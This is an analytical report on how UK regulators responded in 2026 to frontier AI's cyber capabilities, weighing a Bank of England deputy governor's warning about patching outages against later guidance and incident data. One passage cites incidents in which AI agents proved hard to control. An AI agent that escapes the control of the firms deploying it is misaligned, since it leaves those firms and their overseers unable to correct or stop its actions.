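The authorities wrote in a footnote that they were bringing together and reinforcing existing messages and did not intend to introduce new expectations. The PRA and the FCA can penalise a firm for breaking their rules. They also publish expectations, such as those in SS1/21, which explain how they think a firm should comply. According to the footnote, the joint statement adds no new rules or expectations. The Treasury's name on the statement adds some political weight but no legal force.

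The joint statement's wording varies in strength. The authorities write that firms "need to" plan for the risks from frontier AI, and refer there to the operational resilience rules. Most of their requests in the five areas use "should", while their suggestions about insurance and AI-enabled defences use "should consider". The website RegAlert overstated the suggestion about defences in a summary above its copy of the Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), writing that firms "must" adopt them.

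Law firms nevertheless told their clients to take the statement seriously. Baker McKenzie (2026) called it a "clear supervisory signal" of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules, including those on governance, risk management and controls. These broad rules require a firm to have adequate systems and controls, but what counts as adequate depends on the risks it faces.

Suppose a bank takes six weeks to patch a server that anyone on the internet can reach, and a criminal breaks in during the fifth week. A few years ago the bank might have argued that six weeks was normal. After 15 May its supervisors could reply that they had told it in writing that attackers were getting faster and that it should repair flaws more quickly. The rule would be the same, but the bank would find it harder to show that it had complied.

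Hopkins (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, similarly argued that firms should expect closer scrutiny because the conduct regulator, the prudential regulator and the government had all endorsed the same message. In his view, the rules had not changed, but expectations about how firms apply them were rising. That is hard to reconcile with the footnote, since a rising expectation is to some extent a new one. The lawyers are probably right about the practical effect, although they have a commercial interest because supervisory signals prompt firms to buy the advice they sell.

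The suggestion about AI-enabled defences shows the difficulty best, because Baker McKenzie could not tell whether it was meant for every financial firm or only for those that use frontier AI themselves. It advised firms to write down their reasons for using such defences or for doing without them. A small building society that buys nearly all its technology from one supplier might sensibly ask the supplier. But it would still want a record that it had considered the matter, which suggests that "should consider" has some force.

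### Woods's remarks and the statement compared

The table sets what Reuters reported of Woods's remarks beside what the authorities published four days later.

| Subject | Woods, 11 May | Joint statement, 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | They are getting better at finding software flaws | They outdo a skilled practitioner in cyber work |
| Basic security | Firms should improve their cyber hygiene | Firms that underinvested in the fundamentals will become more exposed |
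| Speed | Firms should respond faster | Firms should repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers |
| AI in defence | AI-driven defences will become more important | Firms should consider AI-enabled defences |
| Outages from repairs | Patching is the main driver of outages | Firms should mitigate the "operational risks" of fast repair |
| What to expect | "Quite significant disruption" | Growing threats from malicious use as models improve |
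| Boards, insurance and suppliers | No reported remarks | Advice on each |

Woods's remarks and the joint statement agree on what firms should do but differ on what could go wrong. Woods was thinking of damage that banks cause themselves when they patch in a hurry. The authorities started with malicious use, and by "more disruptive" events they meant attacks.

The joint statement reflects Woods's outage warning only in the clause "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", at the end of the sentence about repairing flaws at speed. The clause is ambiguous. "Doing so" could mean repairing flaws quickly, in which case the risks include the outages Woods described, or it could mean using automation. Baker McKenzie took it the second way and advised firms to manage the risks that automation creates. On that reading, the clause covers a faulty patch installed by an automated system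 but not one installed by hand.

Under either reading, the clause gives a bank little help. Restoring services quickly would shorten an outage, but the authorities did not mention staged releases or faster testing, or say how a bank should weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of a late one. They mostly left banks' engineers to balance speed against stability, as those engineers always have, but linked to further reading from the NCSC, beginning with its patch wave warning, which includes practical advice on these choices.

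### Did Woods frame the statement?

Woods's remarks may have helped frame the joint statement, but the evidence is circumstantial. He spoke on Monday, the statement appeared on Friday, and the two share several themes. As a deputy governor of the Bank with a seat on the FCA's board, he was also well placed to influence it. The FCA's chief executive sits on the PRA's main committee, according to the PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27*, so officials at the two regulators had plenty of chances to exchange views.

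The shared themes are weaker evidence of Woods's influence than they seem, because all of them were in circulation before he spoke. CMORG's co-chairs had recommended using AI in defence on 22 April, and the NCSC's patch wave warning of 1 May had covered urgent patches, unsupported systems and open-source suppliers. CMORG held a webinar on 14 May, which the authorities recommended in the statement the next day. They could have drawn most of the statement from this earlier work without relying on Woods's remarks.

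The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had raised the alarm before Woods did. On 14 April he told an audience at Columbia University in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He wanted central banks and regulators to work out the implications quickly. If the joint statement needed a senior official to set its tone, Bailey could have done so, since he held a higher office than Woods and used stronger terms.

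The authorities did not cite Woods, but this is weak evidence that he had no influence on the statement, since official statements seldom cite officials' remarks and there was no published text of his to link to. His outage warning is a better test, because the other sources had not made that point prominent. If Woods had shaped the statement, the warning would probably be prominent there too. Instead, the statement covers it in eight words, and an engineer checking the draft's instruction that banks patch faster might well have added the same caveat.

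The draft statement may instead have shaped Woods's remarks. Three institutions had to agree on the text, and officials from all of them had been in talks with the NCSC about Mythos since at least 12 April, so drafting had probably started by 11 May. Woods may have seen a draft and previewed it in his remarks, which would explain the overlap at least as well as his remarks having led to the statement. There is no public record of the drafting, so this is a guess. The statement mentions a webinar held only the day before, which suggests that officials were still making changes late in the week, or at least knew the webinar was coming.

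Woods's remarks could have influenced how bankers understood the statement even if they did not affect its wording. His listeners at UK Finance's summit on Monday worked for the kind of firms that received the statement on Friday, so a banker who had heard him would have known what "operational risks" might mean.

There is little sign that Woods's remarks framed the joint statement for people outside the room. Three client notes, by Baker McKenzie, Hopkins and Cooley (*Busy Week for AI*, 2026), mention neither Woods nor the point about outages. Hopkins suggested more frequent patching without noting that this carries its own risk. Three notes are a small sample, and lawyers tend to write about documents rather than speeches. Still, these lawyers were explaining the statement to financial firms, and they read it as a warning about attacks.

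Woods probably prepared some bankers for the statement, but there is no good evidence that he shaped it. His argument appears more clearly in the Bank's own documents that summer. Bailey's warning to Meg Hillier on 9 July about the risks of faster repair is much closer to it than anything in the joint statement, though Bailey may have reached that view independently. In public, attacks remained the main theme. In a later letter to the G20, covered in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*, Bailey called frontier AI the most immediate concern for financial stability because of what it could do to the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

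### From the statement to the guidance of November

The authorities had planned their next large step before Anthropic announced Mythos. In January 2026 the *UK Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), a timetable of planned regulatory work, listed a consultation on how firms manage technology and cyber risk. Neither Woods's warning nor the joint statement prompted the consultation, though events that spring gave the regulators more to cover in it.

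By July the Bank had added frontier AI to the consultation's scope. According to UK Finance, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was also worried that a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution, which could disrupt several firms at once. This resembles the problem Woods described. When a cloud company switches off a service to repair a flaw, its customers at ten banks cannot tell the outage from one caused by an attack. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted that the FCA's September account of firms' experiences again set no new expectations.

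On 19 November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank published two things together, one of which was draft guidance on cyber risk, open for comment until 26 February 2027. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the regulators meant the guidance to clarify how existing rules apply to cyber security, without adding new ones. It is most relevant to firms regulated by both the PRA and the FCA, such as banks, building societies and insurers, but the regulators also want payment companies, electronic money institutions and investment exchanges to read it.

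The other was a set of "effective practices" for managing cyber risk related to AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) explained that these do not bind firms or form part of the regulators' formal expectations, and that the regulators did not open them for consultation. A bank may therefore object to a sentence in the draft guidance in the hope of changing it, but it can decide for itself that one of the AI practices does not suit it, provided it controls the risk some other way.

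The split probably reflects how quickly AI changes. The regulators can rewrite a list of practices whenever the models improve, but formal guidance has to go through months of consultation. Woods had given the same reason in June for not wanting AI rules, and the approach had not changed much under Katharine Braddick. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said the response "shouldn't always be more rules", and that firms had asked the regulators to clarify what good cyber resilience looks like.

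### Exposure management

The regulators' main advice on AI was to move from periodic patching to exposure management. They thought attackers with advanced AI could now exploit some flaws within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months. If a bank scans and patches its systems on the first of each month, criminals could start using a flaw on 3 November and the bank might not find it until 1 December.

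Exposure management differs from this routine in two ways. The bank monitors its systems continuously, starting with those that outsiders can reach and working inwards, as the NCSC had recommended in May. It also looks for anything an attacker could use, including flaws in code, incorrect settings and gaps between security tools.

Suppose the bank learns of a new flaw in the payment library. Under the old routine, the flaw goes on a list with a severity score and waits for the next round of patches. Under exposure management, staff check the same day which of the systems containing the library an attacker could reach. They find one that accepts files from the internet because someone left a setting on by mistake, and they correct it within the hour. Other controls protect the remaining copies of the library, so the bank can spend a week testing the patch before installing it.

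This helps with outages as well as attacks, for the same reason that good cyber hygiene does: the bank can safely test for longer.

Constant monitoring also adds risk, however, because a bank that watches its systems all day will find more settings to correct than one that checks monthly, and each correction can go wrong. If a customer's files really did arrive through that internet connection, the quick correction would cause a small outage.

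The regulators accepted that firms might use AI to do the monitoring, but warned that an advanced model can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice. This makes repeated checks harder to interpret, because a flaw that appears in one check but not the next may have been fixed, or the model may have missed it.

Running the model several times helps somewhat. If it finds a particular flaw in 60% of runs, a single run misses it 40% of the time, but five independent runs all miss it only about 1% of the time. Real runs are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that analyses an old piece of code incorrectly will probably make the same mistake every time. Five runs may also produce more false alarms, and the bank has to check every alarm. This is why the regulators want firms to validate the results and warned that access to advanced AI does not by itself create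 or improve a firm's defences.

### Hot patching as an answer to the outage problem

The November practices come closest to addressing Woods's warning in their advice on patching. In May the authorities had told firms to limit the operational risks of fast repair, without specifying a method. In November the regulators encouraged automatic patching where feasible, and in particular hot patching, which keeps the service running.

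Hot patching almost completely removes the disruption caused by restarts. If a bank has to restart its payment system for ten minutes after each of 60 urgent patches in a year, its customers lose ten hours of service even when every patch works.

Hot patching helps much less with faulty patches, and in the simple model it did not change the number of failed patches. A bank that turns on automatic hot patching for every system at once also risks an accident like CrowdStrike's, so combining it with staged release would be wise.

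"Where feasible" is also an important limit, because a product can accept hot patches only if its supplier designed it to, and many of a bank's older systems were built when nobody expected to change them while they ran. Those are often the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and the bank still has to schedule an interruption to patch them or accept the risk of waiting.

The practices also cover who is responsible when repairs are this fast. The regulators described cyber risk as a core business risk and a responsibility of a firm's leaders. They want boards to seek assurance that controls will work during a real incident, as well as being well designed. Where a firm uses AI, they want human oversight to be "capable of changing outcomes". For a bank whose AI tools choose and install patches overnight, this means somebody on duty must be able to stop a release and restore the old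 version. That person also needs enough time to review each patch, which a manager who has to approve forty before midnight will not have.

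## Whether the disruption came: the record to December 2026

The regulators recommended hot patching in November, six months after Woods's forecast. By then AI had greatly increased the number of flaws that developers had to fix, but it was much less clear whether the repairs had disrupted British finance.

### What would count as the disruption

Woods gave no date for the disruption and no measure of its severity in the remarks Reuters reported, so the forecast cannot be judged simply right or wrong. It came true only if banks had more patches to install, UK financial firms had more outages, and the patches caused the extra outages.

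The cause is the hardest part to establish. Suppose a bank's app fails the day after staff update the library that reads its payment files. To link the failure to AI, an investigator would have to show that the update broke the app, that it fixed a security flaw, and that an AI model had found the flaw. Banks seldom publish that much detail. Barclays, for example, gave only a brief explanation of its January 2025 failure.

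Woods was predicting trouble that banks would face even if every attack failed, so successful attacks don't count, however costly they are. This excludes two losses reported in November that most people would call disruption. The French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said hackers had stolen about €100 million, and the crypto exchange Binance said it had lost $6.3 billion.

If banks installed many more patches over a long period without a rise in outages, that would count against Woods's warning, because it would show that banks can patch faster without breaking things. The seven months to early December are too short to show this. A few months without a rise in outages could also mean that banks were patching slowly, or that developers had not yet written the patches.

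### More flaws, and more repairs

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the number of flaws doubled. The number exploited therefore doubled too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. The 2026 figure may still grow, since criminals sometimes start using a flaw long after its publication.

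Still, the low share gives banks a way to limit the damage. In the simple model of how long a bank should wait, a bank that hurries all of its 1,000 patches a year has about ten outages from them. If it hurries only the patches for the 100 flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and tests the other 900 for the full 20 days, it has about two. But nobody knows in advance which flaws criminals will exploit, and a bank that delays the patch for one of them may suffer a break-in.

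Some of the largest increases were in products that nearly every bank uses. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Mozilla had earlier fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report*.

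The number of flaws is higher than the number of times a bank has to change its systems. The 1,400 flaws that October were spread over many products, and Microsoft normally combines its Windows fixes into a monthly update.

But combining more fixes into one update makes the update more likely to break something. If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of breaking something at a particular bank, an update with 100 fixes would have about a 1% chance of causing trouble, and one with 1,400 fixes would have about a 13% chance. The bank usually can't remove only the faulty fix, so it has to withdraw the whole update, which reopens the holes that the other fixes had closed.

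This is good evidence that suppliers were repairing far more flaws, but weaker evidence of how much work reached banks, since a bank runs only a small part of the world's software and many of the recorded flaws may be trivial. But Woods's argument depended on a sharp rise in urgent repairs, and it would be surprising if such a large increase in repairs to widely used products had not affected banks, which use them too.

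### Flaws still waiting for a repair

In open-source software, by contrast, models found flaws much faster than people fixed them. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws, according to the Bank of England. Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 of them, in 281 projects.

Reporting of flaws sped up over the summer, but repairs did not keep pace. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, about one reported flaw in 23 had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher if the ledger is missing some fixes, and some of the reports will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates.

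The backlog matters for judging the forecast because a patch can cause an outage only after a bank installs it. If outages from open-source repairs have been rare so far, one likely reason is that the volunteers have not finished the repairs. Thousands of patches may still be coming, and they could arrive quickly if AI gets better at writing and testing them.

Banks also had a backlog of flaws to fix. Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, reported the FCA's view that AI was revealing weaknesses because firms' existing controls could not keep up. A bank that has not yet fixed a known flaw still faces the risk that the repair will cause an outage, so autumn 2026 is too early to conclude that the forecast was wrong.

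### Outages at UK financial firms

It is unclear whether British banks had more outages after Woods spoke. The FCA's November figures cover cyber incidents, and the Bank's July report describes the risk of failed patches but does not count any. Large banks have IT failures in most months, and some of those since May may well have followed a hurried patch.

Nine banks and building societies told the Treasury Committee that they had at least 158 failures between them in the 26 months to February 2025, or about six a month. Any future count can be judged against that rate, which would give the same firms about 43 failures in the seven months after the warning. Chance alone could easily raise that number to 50, so a rise of a fifth would be hard to detect. Chance could not reasonably explain a doubling to 85.

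A count would also have to include the length of each outage. If Woods is right, there would be many short failures, which could double the number of incidents while adding little to the total hours. The count would have to cover smaller firms too. The Bank of England noted in July that many smaller firms have less in-house expertise and fewer cyber resources, and may find it harder to absorb the cost of installing their suppliers' fixes faster. A building society whose website fails for three hours after an update may get no national press coverage.

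Even a large rise in outages would not show what caused it. Banks were also replacing old systems and adding AI tools during these months, and either change can bring down a service. The most useful evidence would be a list of outages showing which began with a security patch, how long the bank had tested the patch, and whether other banks installed it without trouble. The reporting rules that start in March 2027 may provide some of this information.

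### The outages of 11 to 17 November

In one week of November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. These failures looked at first like the kind of event Woods had warned about. The Associated Press described the week in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

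The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. There is no good reason to assume that a change to Microsoft's systems caused it, though Microsoft's statement does not rule that out.

Clusters like this can also happen by chance. To use invented numbers, if 200 organisations were prominent enough for a serious outage to make national news, and each had one every two years, there would be about two such outages in an average week. Five or more would fall in the same week two or three times a year without any common cause. The aviation failure was unusually severe, but that is a separate matter from the timing.

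The NSA's outage is the exception, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to patching flaws that AI had found. It is the clearest public example of the process Woods described, in which an organisation hurries to fix newly discovered flaws and breaks its own systems. The NSA employs some of the world's best security specialists, so skill alone evidently does not prevent such failures.

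But the NSA is an American intelligence agency, and its systems may have little in common with a British bank's. One official explanation is also not a full technical account. The case shows that the kind of failure Woods described can happen at a serious institution, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens in UK finance.

JPMorgan Chase is the only financial firm in the group. It was also among the first organisations with access to Mythos, so it probably had more AI-found flaws to repair than most banks. That is a reason to ask whether patching caused its outage, but it is not evidence that it did. Until the bank or a regulator says more, the outage supports the forecast no better than any other bank outage would.

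### Cyber incidents in October

Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 (Seers, 2026, *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*). The only higher month was June 2023, with 49, when criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, file-transfer software that many companies used. Financial News put the October figure 52% above the previous 18-month peak in May 2025, which implies 25 incidents that month.

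These incidents are different from the outages Woods predicted. A cyber incident usually involves an attack on a firm or the theft of its data. If a bank's own engineers install a faulty patch and payments stop, that is a technology failure and may not count as a cyber incident. The October figure is therefore not a reliable measure of outages caused by faulty patches.

More attacks give banks more reason to hurry their repairs, but the monthly total does not show how the attackers got in. Some may have used stolen passwords or tricked an employee, which faster patching would not have prevented.

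It is also hard to say how unusual October was. Simms (2026, *FOI*) obtained a figure of 63 incidents for all of 2025/26 through a freedom of information request, down from almost four times as many four years earlier. If both sets of figures count the same things, firms reported more than half as many incidents in October alone as in all of 2025/26.

However, the difference looks too large to trust. If the year ran from April to March, it included the 25 incidents of May 2025, leaving only 38 for the other eleven months, or three or four a month. October would then have had about eleven times as many incidents as an ordinary month. That is possible, but the figures from the request and the monthly series may well be based on different definitions of an incident.

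Shepherd wrote of a "dramatic increase in attack volumes", but one month of reports is weak evidence of that. A single flaw at a shared supplier can lead dozens of firms to file reports at once, as happened with MOVEit. Firms may also have become quicker to report incidents after the authorities urged them over the summer to take cyber risk seriously.

Figures from outside finance make it more likely that the increase was real. Organisations of all kinds reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, between July and September. That was a record for any three months, according to Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*. Security companies blamed AI and criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. Some were so busy that they turned clients away. So the rise in attacks was probably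 not confined to banks or to one unusual month at the FCA, though it is uncertain how much of it AI caused.

### What firms told the regulators

In November the Bank and the FCA also published survey results on how firms saw the threat. 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to change the risks they faced to a moderate or high degree within two years. 64% named vulnerability management and patching when asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention.

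Business Quarter and Financial News do not report how many firms answered, so it is hard to know how far these percentages apply to the whole sector. The Bank and the FCA also conducted a broader survey that year, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth on the subject, but neither outlet says whether the percentages came from it.

The wording also means that the 88% can't be read as the share of firms expecting outages, let alone outages caused by patches. "Moderate or high" combines firms that expect some extra work with firms that expect serious trouble. An impact on a firm's risk profile could come from attacks, repairs or a supplier's failure, and better AI defences might even reduce some risks.

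Firms were already worried about cyber-attacks before Mythos. In the Bank's Systemic Risk Survey for the first half of 2026, which it ran before the newest models appeared, 82% of respondents put a cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% thought cyber risk was the biggest. Respondents to the two surveys answered different questions, so the results don't show whether concern had risen by November.

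The 64% figure is more useful for testing Woods's argument, because it suggests that firms were responding to AI as the argument requires. Most of the firms that answered gave the greatest extra attention to finding and repairing flaws. If managers had treated the new models mainly as a reason to train staff or buy insurance, there would be less reason to expect a surge in changes to banks' systems.

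Managers' attention could increase or reduce outages. Asking every morning how many flaws remain open may encourage engineers to cut their tests short, while paying for more test systems and freeing up engineers would make patching faster and safer. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these responses.

### How the Bank's judgement changed from July to November

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee sets out its view of the main risks to the financial system in a *Financial Stability Report* twice a year. In both reports after Woods's warning, published on 7 July and 26 November, the Committee judged that AI had increased cyber and operational risks. The July report contains the fuller version of Woods's argument.

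In July the Bank of England set out three scenarios for how the new models could affect finance. They differed in how much further the models improved, how quickly criminals got hold of them, and how quickly firms adapted. The committee expected banks to have to patch faster and more often "in any scenario", which would lead to more errors and a higher risk of disruption.

In the best scenario, large firms and their suppliers find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, so the number of unrepaired flaws stays roughly stable. Even then, banks have to continuously apply large numbers of patches, and some fixes cause outages. Woods said something very close to this in May.

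In another scenario, the biggest firms cope but smaller suppliers do not, and trouble at one supplier spreads to many institutions. In the worst scenario, attackers gain powerful models quickly, the number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply, and firms may have to take emergency action before properly testing their patches. Suppliers may also be unable to help all their customers at once. The committee gave no probabilities for the three scenarios, so the report can't be used to calculate how likely the disruption was.

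The committee also told firms to plan for more flaws and faster patching as conditions that may last, "rather than a temporary surge". The term patch wave, by contrast, suggests that the trouble will pass once developers have cleared the old flaws. If the change is lasting, a bank will need permanently faster testing, because having its engineers work through one summer won't be enough.

The July report supports Woods less strongly than it seems to, because he sat on the committee until 30 June and the Bank finalised the report's main sections on 26 June. The report shows that the committee accepted his reasoning, but it is not an independent check. It was also a forecast, with figures on flaws that showed more repairs were coming but no examples of British banks that had broken their systems while making such repairs.

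Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, stressed that the Bank did not know whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more. Woods's forecast does not depend on the answer, since either side can find flaws that banks then have to patch.

By the autumn, officials were giving more attention to large, connected failures. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey wrote that financial institutions should prepare for much more severe scenarios instead of smaller, isolated ones, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. That is reasonable for someone responsible for the whole system, but a bank that prepares only for one enormous failure may do little about the frequent small ones that hurried patching is more likely to cause.

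In November the Bank of England judged that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and become a more prominent threat to financial stability. In the opening summary, it attributed this to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and firms' growing dependence on the same technology and suppliers. It also cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups.

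The concern had therefore widened since July, when it was mainly that models would find flaws that firms would have to repair. Agents that are hard to control could cause an outage even if no flaw or patch was involved. Milliken and Seers reported that Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, had already suggested at the end of June that AI agents might need their own rules, because the existing ones "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Woods had argued against AI rules earlier that month.

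The November summary also calls the UK financial system "resilient". In context, the word refers mainly to how the system coped with volatile markets, higher interest rates and the conflict in the Middle East. It does not establish that the disruption never came, since a bank with plenty of capital can still have an app that often fails. The judgement that operational risks have risen is about what could happen, and does not show that an outage occurred.

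### The 2027 stress test

The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector would respond to serious AI-related disruption and restore their services, and how the disruption would affect financial stability.

The authorities were already preparing for some of this disruption. In October CMORG simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. In December the financial authorities were due to rehearse how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. Because attackers' abilities had changed, the Bank was also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attackers to look for weaknesses at financial firms.

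These exercises are well suited to testing the risk of many firms failing together, which the committee had wanted tests to emphasise more. They can also expose practical problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as ten banks expecting the same supplier's engineers to help them at the same time. But they cannot show how often real patches fail or settle what happened in 2026.

Business Quarter's account leaves open whether the 2027 scenario will begin with an attack or a repair. A scenario based on Woods's argument would not need a successful attacker. A supplier might issue an urgent patch on a Friday, and most large banks might install it over the weekend. On Monday morning, several would find payments failing. Each would have to choose between restoring the old version, which has a flaw criminals would now know about, and keeping customers waiting for a corrected patch. The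 authorities would have to decide what to do if all the affected banks wanted to restore the old version at once.
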